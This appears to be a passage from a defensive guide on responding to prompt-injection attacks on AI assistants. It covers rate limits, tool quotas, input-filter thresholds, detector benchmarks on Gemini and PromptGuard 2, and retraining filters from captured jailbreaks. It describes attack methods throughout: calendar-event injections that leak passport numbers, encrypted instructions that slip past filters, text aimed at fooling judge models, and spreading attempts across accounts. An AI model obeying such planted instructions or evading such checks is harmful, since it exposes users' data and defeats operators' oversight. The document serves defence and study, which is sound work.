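Users who turn on the protection lose some of ChatGPT's most useful features. A journalist could not rely on ChatGPT for this morning's news, and an assistant who uses Agent Mode to book travel would have to do it by hand. OpenAI says that most people don't need the protection. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, considers the loss of features worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle. Willison (2026), however, concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined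 attempt to steal data.

Users can also lift the mode for a single conversation, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. This makes the mode more convenient, but people are most likely to lift it when they need the live web. The conversation then has both outside text and a way to send data out.

The mode is most useful to an organisation that has set it up before an attack. Administrators switch it on by creating a role in the workspace settings and choosing which apps the role may use. A finance team, for example, might still be able to read its accounting records but not send them anywhere. Working under the role for a day would show which tasks it blocks. During an attack, administrators could then assign the role first to the people who handle the most sensitive data, and leave everyone else's tools on while they investigate.

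## Rate limits and the number of attempts an attacker gets

An operator that needs to keep a tool running during an attack can set a rate limit, which caps how many requests or actions an account, address or agent is allowed in a given time. Customers can still use the tool, but an attacker who needs many attempts has to wait longer for one to succeed. The length of the delay depends on how likely each attempt is to work. Some attackers succeed on the first attempt, and a rate limit doesn't delay them.

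### The token bucket

Many services enforce their limits with a token bucket. The server keeps a count of permits for each user, up to a maximum of b. (The permits are called tokens, but they are unrelated to the pieces of words, also called tokens, that a model reads.) Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses requests when none are left. It adds r permits an hour until the count is back at b. A user can therefore make at most b + rt requests in t hours.

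If a bucket holds 100 permits and refills at 10 an hour, an attacker who starts with a full bucket can send 110 requests in the first hour and 10 in each hour after that. An engineer who responds by cutting only the refill rate still leaves the attacker a burst of 100 requests. The engineer also has to lower the capacity, and should check that the change empties buckets that were already full.

Anthropic uses this method for the API that gives other companies' software access to its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a short burst can exceed the limit. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate caps on requests, input text and output text. A program that exceeds a cap gets an error with the required waiting time, which helps an honest customer's software but also lets an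 attacker's script run at exactly the permitted speed.

These limits apply to a whole organisation. If a shop builds its chatbot on Claude, all the shop's customers share one allowance. A single attacker could use it up and shut the others out, so the shop needs to set its own limit for each customer.

### What to count

| What the limit counts | What it slows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per account or API key | One person trying many wordings | The attacker opens more accounts |
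| Requests per network address | Many accounts run from one computer | Attackers change address, and a whole office may share one |
| Messages per session | Long conversations that gradually steer the model | The attacker starts a new session |
| Amount of text | Very long inputs | A hostile instruction can be one sentence |
| Requests from all users together | Attacks spread over many accounts | The attacker can lock customers out |
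| Tool calls | The actions of a hijacked agent | One call may do the damage |

OWASP prefers limits on each user, key or session, or on each network address if the operator can't identify users. It also favors a cap on total use to counter attackers who work through many accounts, and suggests making new accounts harder to get, for example with identity checks. Some systems shouldn't have such limits at all. For example, a model that helps dispatch ambulances has to answer every request, even in a sudden rush.

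Well-funded attackers can get around limits on accounts and addresses. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party services that disguised their origin. That dispute is about copying a model's abilities, which usually takes far more queries than an injection does.

### Microsoft's caps on Bing Chat

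The best-known session limit dates from 17 February 2023, ten days after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft limited each user to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one message and its reply. Users had published long conversations in which Bing Chat became hostile or, in one case, professed love for a journalist. Microsoft said very long sessions confused the model.

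By Microsoft's count, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The five-turn cap was more of a nuisance because people still working on a question had to start again with a chatbot that no longer had the earlier messages. After complaints, Microsoft raised the caps to 6 and 60 within four days, and to 30 and 300 by June.

The cap suited a problem that built up over many turns and disappeared in a new conversation, but it was a poor defence against prompt injection. Earlier that month, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had got Bing Chat to reveal its confidential codename with a single message.

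### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.5%, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 39% within 100 and 99.3% within 1,000.

On average the attacker needs 1/p attempts, or 200 in this example. At 60 attempts an hour, that takes 3.3 hours. If responders cut the limit to 10 an hour per account, the expected wait for an attacker with one account rises to 20 hours, and the chance of a success in the first hour falls from 26% to 4.9%. But an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 500 attempts an hour, for an expected wait of 24 minutes.

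TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives realistic values of p for GPT-5.6 Sol, where about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. At 10 attempts an hour from one account, an attacker would expect to wait more than eight days for a direct attack to succeed and less than three hours for an indirect one. Both rates are averages over the attacks that OpenAI tried, and a skilled attacker may do better.

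The delay that rate limits impose on an attacker helps only if responders use it. OWASP recommends logging every breach of a limit and, where appropriate, starting the incident procedure. An attacker who stays just below the limit creates no such log entry, so analysts should also look for accounts that stay close to it for hours.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula may not fit attackers who adapt or targets that differ in difficulty. Both cases violate the assumption of independence, but they push the result in opposite directions.

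The formula overestimates an attacker's chances when some targets are harder to attack than others. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in which an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in nearly every scenario, but the attacker succeeded in only 27. The successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, where the formula gives 99%.

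An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, mostly with injections found on real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When software revised each failed injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

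| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | over 99% | 68% of scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browsing | 2.05% at first | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, browsing | 0.49% at first | 64 | 27% | 65% |

In the browsing tests, GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but failed about twice as often once the attacker could revise them. The success rate of a first attempt is therefore a poor basis for choosing a limit.

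The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. An operator could reasonably set a tighter limit for an agent that clicks through websites than for one that edits code.

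A long run of failed attacks is only limited evidence that later ones will fail. After 6,000 injection attempts against one assistant had failed, Willison (2026) wrote that this did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too. Even if all attempts had the same chance of success, 6,000 failures would make a success rate above about 0.05% unlikely, but at 0.05% another 1,000 attempts would still have a 39% chance of at least one success.

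### Experiments that varied the number of attempts

Most experiments on attempt budgets have tested jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tried to get four models to produce 50 kinds of harmful answer, with up to 100 attempts at each. A separate model graded the answers. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of the 50 for which the attack got at least a nearly complete set of harmful instructions, and the second is the share for which it got a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

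| Model | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 90% / 72% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% / 48% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 36% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 90% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that limiting attempts can make a strong model much safer but has little effect on a weak one. The first figures support this conclusion, but the second do not, because stopping at 10 attempts cuts the attacker's success rate against Llama from 90% to 36%, a larger drop than for the strongest model. A limit can still protect a weak model if the attacker needs complete rather than partial success.

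Attack methods also differ greatly in how many tries they need. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on 200 harmful requests and five models, mostly with a limit of 100 calls. The quickest method succeeded on 98.7% of requests and used 3.9 calls on average. Another succeeded on 81.3% but used an average of 42.5 calls. A cap of 10 calls would have badly hampered the slower method but hardly affected the quicker one.

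Repeating the same request can also work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2, a model from 2023. Every request succeeded at least once according to a simple test for refusal phrases, but only half did according to a stricter evaluator. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent, so the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined.

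Google DeepMind has since tested how the number of attempts affects prompt injection itself. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) placed hostile text in tool results in 100 scenarios and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the text's instruction to make an unrelated tool call. Their strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of seven models, in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Over the same range of queries, its success rate against two mid-ranking Gemini models rose from 66% to 90% and from 69% to 94%. Against the other four models, it succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios within 150 queries.

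Stopping at 150 queries prevented more than half of the successes against the strongest model, about a quarter of those against the two in the middle, and almost none of those against the others. This agrees with the main jailbreak result, though Google had turned off the Gemini defences that work outside the model. The experiment also shows that a per-account limit can be weak. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and made at most 20 queries each, so a cap of 20 queries per account would not have stopped any of them if each had used its own account.

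The jailbreak results apply fairly well to direct injection, because in both cases the attacker sees the reply and can try again from an account that the operator can limit. The results apply less well to indirect injection, where the attacker may never see why a planted text failed. Anthropic similarly says that its own tests gave the attacker many attempts at known scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly.

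Changing the model can reduce an attacker's chance of success more than changing the limit. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports benchmark results in which an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, and a 3.1% chance with a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September report, which uses a newer version of the benchmark with more attacks, puts the chance of success within 15 attempts at 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

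But even a very low cap fails against a good enough attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later used for testing. Against Opus 5, 90.93% of this attacker's attempts succeeded. Extra checks on incoming text cut this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. At 18.21%, the formula gives a 45% chance of success within three attempts. Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions.

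### Why one document can be enough

A limit on incoming requests counts what users send, so it misses indirect injections. When an agent reads the hostile text, its user has made only an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the morning's email.

Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it. If the email had a 0.5% chance of working in each inbox, the attacker could expect about five successes and would have a 99.3% chance of at least one. The attacker makes 1,000 attempts, but each user's account records only one request, which is far below any rate limit.

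An attacker who subscribes to the same product can also test an email on a personal account until it works, then send it to the victim. A limit on accounts slows this testing only if it happens on the operator's own service, and has no effect if the attacker uses a similar model on their own computer. In one of Anthropic's browser tests with additional safeguards turned off, attacks that red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) had developed against an older Claude model still worked on Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios.

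Responders can count documents instead. A mail server can delay messages when a new sender writes to hundreds of employees in a few minutes, or when many inboxes receive nearly identical text. The delay gives analysts time to examine a mass mailing before any agent reads it. It won't help with a single email to a well-chosen person, or with a web page that users' agents visit on their own.

### Quotas on tool calls and outgoing data

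A quota on an agent's actions applies regardless of how the hostile text got in, and the token bucket formula gives an upper bound on the damage. Suppose an agent may send 5 emails to new outside addresses, plus one more each hour. If responders discover a hijacking after four hours, the agent has sent at most 9 such emails. Without a quota, an agent sending one every 30 seconds would have sent 480.

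A single email can carry an entire customer list, so the harm depends on more than the number of messages. The operator should also cap how many records the agent may read for one task and how much data it may send out. In the hypothetical support desk incident, a quota of one customer's records per ticket would have limited the leak to at most one person instead of three, and few legitimate tickets need more.

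Quotas do little when a single action can do all the damage. An API key is only a few dozen characters long, so it fits in one message. One payment can empty an account, and one command can delete a database. Such actions should require a person's approval or be unavailable to the agent. Willison still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

The software that carries out the agent's actions has to count them, because a hijacked agent could ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. It should also count across sessions. Otherwise the attacker can get a fresh quota by starting a new conversation or reaching another user's agent.

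Counting messages to each destination can reveal a mass attack that per-user limits would miss. If an email sent to a thousand inboxes makes agents forward messages to the attacker, each agent may send only one message, but all of them go to the same address. A mail server could hold further messages to an outside address once agents for, say, five different users have written to it, if nobody in the organisation had used that address before. An attacker can get around this by using many addresses, though setting them up takes extra work.

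When an agent reaches its quota, the software should hold the next action for a person to review. Discarding it would lose the work of honest users, and the held actions may be the first evidence of an attack. Some legitimate jobs, such as sending month-end invoices, will also exceed the quota. An administrator can approve a temporary increase for them, but should do so on a settings page that the agent can't reach, since an injected instruction could otherwise make the agent raise its own quota.

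## Tightening input filters on Gemini and other assistants

Unlike rate limits and quotas, an input filter examines the content of a message, so responders can try to stop one attack while other users keep working. They can tighten a filter within minutes by adding a rule that blocks a pattern seen in the attack or by making an existing classifier stricter, but either change can also block harmless requests.

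### Adding a rule or lowering the threshold

A filter rule looks for something specific, such as a link to the attacker's website or a phrase from the hostile text. A rule that matches only the attacker's web address will rarely flag an innocent message, but it fails as soon as the attacker registers another address. A rule that matches wording is harder to avoid but makes more mistakes, since a customer may reasonably ask a support agent to ignore an earlier email. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three trained classifiers on 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The classifiers flagged between 13% and 46% of the prompts, whereas a rule based on those words alone would have flagged them all.

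Rules work best against copies of an attack that responders have already seen, such as those sent in a mass mailing. For subtle indirect injections in general, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the ceiling on detection by pattern matching at about 35% to 45%, based on three collections of test attacks.

A classifier is a trained model that gives each input a score, often an estimated probability that the input is an attack. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, blocks more attacks but also more harmless inputs.

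Some operators instead ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. Rewording that question can change the results as much as moving a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings with a Llama model. The lowest detection rate for indirect injections was 11%, with 1.4% false positives, and the highest was 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

### What seven more stopped attacks cost

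Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. At its normal setting, the input filter blocks 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. That is 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is an attack.

Responders lower the threshold, which raises the share of attacks stopped to 97% and the share of harmless requests blocked to 5%. The filter now stops 97 attacks and blocks 49,995 harmless requests. For each of the seven additional attacks it stops, it blocks about 5,700 more harmless requests.

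If each wrongly blocked request costs the operator 50 cents in support time and lost business, the stricter setting costs about $20,000 a day. That is worthwhile if each additional attack it stops would have done more than about $2,900 of harm.

That calculation assumes that every attack that gets past the filter succeeds. If only 4% do, which is about the rate OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successful attack would have to cost about $71,000 to justify the stricter setting. An attack on an agent that can make large payments might cost that much, but an attack on one that only recommends recipes would not.

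The calculation changes during a mass attack. If 10,000 of the million requests are hostile, the stricter setting stops 700 more attacks and blocks 39,600 more harmless requests, or about 57 harmless requests for each additional attack stopped. At a 4% success rate, the stricter setting now pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than about $700. Once the mass attack ends, the original calculation applies again.

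Responders can also apply the stricter setting only where an attack is likely or would do serious harm. Suppose 50,000 of the daily requests combine text from an unknown outside source with a tool that can send data, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks.

| Setting | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Additional blocks per additional attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for all requests | 90 | 9,999 | – |
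| Stricter for all requests | 97 | 49,995 | 5,714 |
| Stricter for risky requests only | 95.6 | 11,996 | 357 |

The targeted setting provides most of the benefit for about 5% of the additional cost. It depends on guessing well where the attacks are, so responders should check their guess against the attacks they have captured.

These figures count each request once, but an agent may read many pages during one task. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one page in 18% of harmless 20-page tasks. If it wrongly flags 5% of pages, it will do so in 64% of those tasks.

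Experiments with agents have also found high rates of unnecessary blocking. *SkillHarm* (2026) used two models to check every step in 200 recorded agent runs covering two types of attack. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of successful attacks of one type and 12% of the other, but blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 26% and 14%, but missed 36% and 44% of successful attacks.

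### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

An attacker who notices a filter will try to write prompts that evade it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors work against attackers who do this. In the paper's main comparison, Gemini 2.0 could read and edit a user's calendar, and the earlier conversation contained the user's passport number. The attacker shared a calendar event containing hidden instructions. The user then asked Gemini to summarize the event, and the attack succeeded if Gemini copied the passport number into the event's description, where the attacker could read it.

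Three automated methods wrote the hostile text. Two produced ordinary sentences, and the third added strings of random-looking words. With no defence in place, each method succeeded in at least 96% of 500 test conversations.

The researchers then added one detector at a time. Fixed attacks used text the software had developed against the undefended model. For adaptive attacks, the software developed the text with the detector switched on, so it could adjust the text based on what got through. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three methods. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini followed it and the detector missed it.

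| Detector | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Measures how improbable the retrieved text is as language | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini itself whether there was an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Asks a separate model to examine the retrieved text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Asks a separate model whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

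The perplexity filter can detect gibberish, but an attacker can evade it by writing normal sentences. Self-reflection did much worse once the attack software could adapt to it.

The retrieved data classifier shows the opposite pattern, which seems odd because an adaptive attacker has more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attack software poor feedback about how to improve, although older attacks still get past them. An operator should test a filter against both kinds of attack and plan for the worse result.

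In earlier experiments with Gemini 1.5, the retrieved data classifier wrongly flagged 31.1% of harmless email summaries with Pro and 82.1% with Flash. These rates may be so high because the harmless emails were spam and the classifier used a model trained to recognise offensive or dangerous content. Self-reflection wrongly flagged 2% with Pro and none with Flash.

The researchers also tested a lower threshold on a detector that looks for shifts in a model's internal attention. On Gemma 2, a smaller open model, the lower threshold raised detection to 87% for one attack method and 69% for another. It also raised false positives to 10%, which would mean almost 100,000 blocked requests a day in the example above.

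Responders can also change the model's instructions. When the researchers added a warning after the retrieved text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, the best adaptive attack succeeded 10.8% of the time. On Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections, the same kind of warning cut the strongest attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. An operator could add such a warning quickly, but it may stop users from sharing their own data with people they trust. Shi and colleagues also caution that the warning may work less well against attacks that need several actions.

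### Detectors that read the hostile text

The retrieved data classifier has to read the attacker's text to judge it. If the classifier is a language model, the attacker can include instructions for it too.

Biswas tested this weakness with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model used as a judge. Adding a claim that the content was safe raised the share of attacks the judge missed from 70.8% to 80.9%. The same claim lowered the miss rate of PromptGuard 2, a classifier that only produces a score, from 55.7% to 4.3%, because the claim itself looked like an attack.

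Google's user instruction classifier avoids most of this risk because it never processes the retrieved text. It is more a check on the agent's actions than an input filter, because it compares the user's request with what Gemini is about to do. A request to summarise a calendar event gives no reason to edit the event, so the mismatch is obvious without knowing what the attacker wrote.

The method works less well when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If a user asks the agent to forward work emails to another account, an injection might only need to change the address. An attacker could also try to make Gemini produce a tool call that contains instructions for the classifier, though this requires deceiving both models. Shi and colleagues did not measure the classifier's false positive rate, so operators would need to measure how often it blocks legitimate actions.

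### PromptGuard 2 as a fast first check

Checking every input with a large model is slow and expensive. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is small enough to check text before an agent reads it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. On a data-centre graphics chip, they take 92 and 19 milliseconds respectively to check 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

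The larger version detected 97.5% of attacks in Meta's English test set and the smaller one detected 88.7%, both at a 1% false positive rate. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, the larger version cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. However, the runs contained only one type of attack, and the attacker could not adapt to the filter.

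LlamaFirewall, the open-source system that includes PromptGuard 2, can drop a suspicious web page and let the agent continue with the others. This is often better than blocking the whole request, because the user then loses only one source to a false positive instead of the whole answer. Engineers can also add their own pattern rules.

Another of its components, AlignmentCheck, compares an agent's actions with the user's goal, much as Google's user instruction classifier does. Together, the two components cut the attack success rate in the recorded runs to 1.75%, but the share of tasks completed fell to 42.7%.

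PromptGuard 2 did much worse when Biswas tested it on other kinds of attack in 2026. Biswas set each version's threshold to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts and kept that threshold for every test.

| Type of attack | Missed by the larger version | Missed by the smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Direct injections | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams or misinformation inserted in documents | 21.7% | 90.0% |
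| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The results differ from Meta's partly because Meta designed PromptGuard 2 to recognise explicit jailbreak wording, after an earlier version with a broader purpose produced too many false positives. Many of the attacks Biswas used in documents contained no such wording. The 150 instructions in the last row were also fairly mild, such as orders to translate the answer or replace words with emoji, so the results may not apply to attempts to steal data.

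Lowering the threshold would not help much with those instructions. The attacks that PromptGuard 2 missed scored close to zero, much like harmless documents. Even at the threshold Biswas used, the larger version flagged 14.5% of harmless documents and missed 69.3% of the instructions. Raising the threshold until false positives fell to 1% increased the miss rate to 96.0%.

Responders should run the captured attack through the classifier before changing the threshold. If the attack scores just below the threshold, lowering it slightly may stop the attack. If the score is very low, such as 0.001, they should keep the threshold as it is and write a rule or restrict a tool instead. Sending borderline cases to a person won't catch such an attack either, because its score is too low to count as borderline.

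### Detectors tested in 2026

Stronger general-purpose models still produce false positives. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models as detectors on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained injections. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. The detection rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates they published for HTML pages.

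| Detector | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. Its false positive rate rose to 7.4% when the researchers converted the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format. Operators should test a detector on text in the format their agent reads.

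Checking a million pages with the small detector would cost about $180, compared with at least $18,950 with the frontier models, so an operator under attack could afford to check everything.

A separate check can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent, because recognising an attack and resisting it during a task are evidently different abilities. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same injection when asked only to classify the page.

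### Text that a filter cannot read

A filter cannot block hostile instructions if it cannot read them. Arntz (2026) reports in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that researchers got encrypted instructions past the safeguards of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. The assistants reportedly then decrypted the text with their own code tools.

In Grok, the attack could steal a user's name, approximate location and conversation history, while in Gemini it produced content that the model normally refuses to write. The researchers reported the Grok flaw in June 2026, but xAI had not acted when Arntz wrote about it on 25 August. Google had improved Gemini's defences without fully fixing the flaw. The researchers withheld the full details of their method because xAI had been slower than Google to respond, and the Grok flaw exposed private data.

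A stricter threshold on incoming text would do little here. Operators can run the filter again on whatever a tool returns, since the instructions are readable by then. They can also turn off the code tool while the agent handles outside text.

### Testing a rule in log-only mode

In log-only mode, a filter records the inputs a new rule would have blocked but lets them through. Responders can then find the rule's mistakes before they affect customers. The attack also gets through, so responders should first disable the tool the attack uses or hold the agent's actions for approval.

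Responders can test a new filter rule faster by replaying saved traffic than by waiting for new requests. If they run the rule on requests from before the attack began, nearly everything it flags will be a false positive. Finding no matches among 3,000 typical harmless requests makes a false positive rate above 0.1% unlikely. But for a service with a million requests a day, a 0.1% rate would wrongly block about 1,000 requests a day, so a larger sample is better.

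The test set should include harmless messages that resemble the attack, such as a customer's complaint that quotes the hostile email or a security bulletin about it. Responders also need to confirm that the rule catches the captured attack and several reworded versions. When Biswas used a language model to reword attacks, the larger PromptGuard 2 model's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the attacks' success rate against a small model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%.

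Live traffic still matters because the saved requests may not cover everything customers do. Reviewers will probably find that most of what a filter flags is harmless. Chen and colleagues collected about 1.1 million pages that a working browser agent's classifier had flagged or that matched its pattern rules. Three models then judged each page twice, and only 5.3% of pages received at least four of six votes that they contained an injection.

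A very narrow rule, such as a block on one hostile file, can skip the log-only period because it is unlikely to match anything else. Responders should wait longer before enforcing a rule that matches common words or lowers the threshold for all users.

### Expiry and reverting

Nelson and colleagues advise deciding in advance how long a measure should last. This applies to emergency rules too, because the people who wrote them will soon be busy with something else. A lower threshold that affects every customer should expire sooner than a narrow rule. The entry in the filter's settings should also name an owner and the incident, so whoever finds it later can tell why it exists.

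When the date arrives, the software can switch the rule back to log-only mode instead of deleting it. The owner can then renew the rule for another fixed period if it still matches attacks, or remove it if it matches only harmless requests. Developers can train the classifier on the captured attacks, but the emergency rule should stay until tests show that the new version catches them.

Responders may also have to revert a change early, so before making it they should save the old settings and agree on a limit for reverting, such as twice the expected number of blocked requests in an hour. Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem. After reverting, an engineer should resend a few of the wrongly blocked requests to confirm that they now get through.

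## Retraining a filter from observed attacks

An emergency rule stops copies of a known attack. To stop new attacks of the same kind, developers can retrain the filter, but training usually takes many examples and responders may have captured only one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) addressed this shortage by having a language model write variants of each captured attack.

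### The Rapid Response experiment

The experiment used jailbreaks and covered six published attack strategies. One makes harmful requests in code, for example, and another steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several messages. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. **Capture.** They took one or more successful jailbreaks from each strategy.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarised how a captured jailbreak worked, then wrote new ones in the same style for other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
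3. **Update.** The researchers used the captured jailbreaks, the variants and a set of harmless prompts to change the defence.
4. **Test.** They tried new jailbreaks from the same strategies, then altered versions that the defence had not seen, such as a different code. They also counted how often the system refused harmless prompts from real ChatGPT users.

With one captured example per strategy, the best update method cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen versions. Both figures are averages over three models, including GPT-4o.

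Variants made up most of the training material. When the researchers trained the same filter on the captured examples alone, about 12% of attacks in the two tests combined still succeeded. Adding all the variants reduced that to about 1.3%. Which model wrote the variants mattered less, since replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%.

### Five ways to update the defence

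Peng and colleagues compared five methods, all using the same captured attacks and variants.

| Method | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Developers train the filter, itself a language model, on the new examples | Largest reduction in both tests and little rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | A model writes patterns that match the attacks but not harmless prompts | More than 15-fold reduction on known strategies, much weaker on unseen versions |
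| Embedding classifier | Software turns each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier sorts them | Also much weaker on unseen versions |
| Examples in the filter's prompt | The filter sees the five most similar known attacks each time it checks a message | Held up better on unseen versions than patterns or embeddings |
| Added instructions | Software adds text to the user's message to neutralise the attack | Sometimes did better on unseen versions, but gained little from more variants |

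All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned filter, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. They had also trained it on harmless prompts from the same collection they used for testing, so an operator whose customers write differently might see more false positives.

An operator can use these methods in sequence during an incident. Google starts with quick configuration changes such as text patterns and retrains its classifiers afterwards, according to Gavish. An operator that rents its filter and can't retrain it may still be able to put examples of the attack in the filter's prompt.

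### Applying the method to prompt injection

The Rapid Response results may not carry over fully to indirect injection. The attacker in a jailbreak asks for something harmful, which helps the filter recognize the attack. But someone who attacks an agent by email may only ask it to forward a message, as a legitimate sender might.

Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response suits attacks in which each success does little harm, because developers then have time to fix the problem. If a single email makes an agent send out a customer list, retraining the filter can't undo the leak, though it may protect the next company attacked.

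Google nevertheless uses much the same steps for indirect injections in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace products. Gavish describes a catalogue of attacks found by staff, automated tools and outside researchers, or reported publicly. Staff reproduce each new attack, check for duplicates, label its technique and impact, and assign it to someone. Software then writes variants, which engineers divide into training and test sets. To measure the effect of each updated defence, the engineers run simulated attacks with and without it. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates.

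### Retrained filters in Anthropic's and Sangfor's products

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of rapid response on filters meant to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that testers had written to defeat an earlier filter and split them by date. After training on variants of the older half, the filter let through 0.53% of attacks in the newer half, down from 11%. Splitting by date is a more realistic test than sorting attacks by strategy, because the later prompts could contain ideas nobody had tried before.

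Creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deployment could add days. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix within days could still interrupt the project.

Anthropic retrained a filter after a report in June 2026 that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer whose harmless request is blocked may still get an answer.

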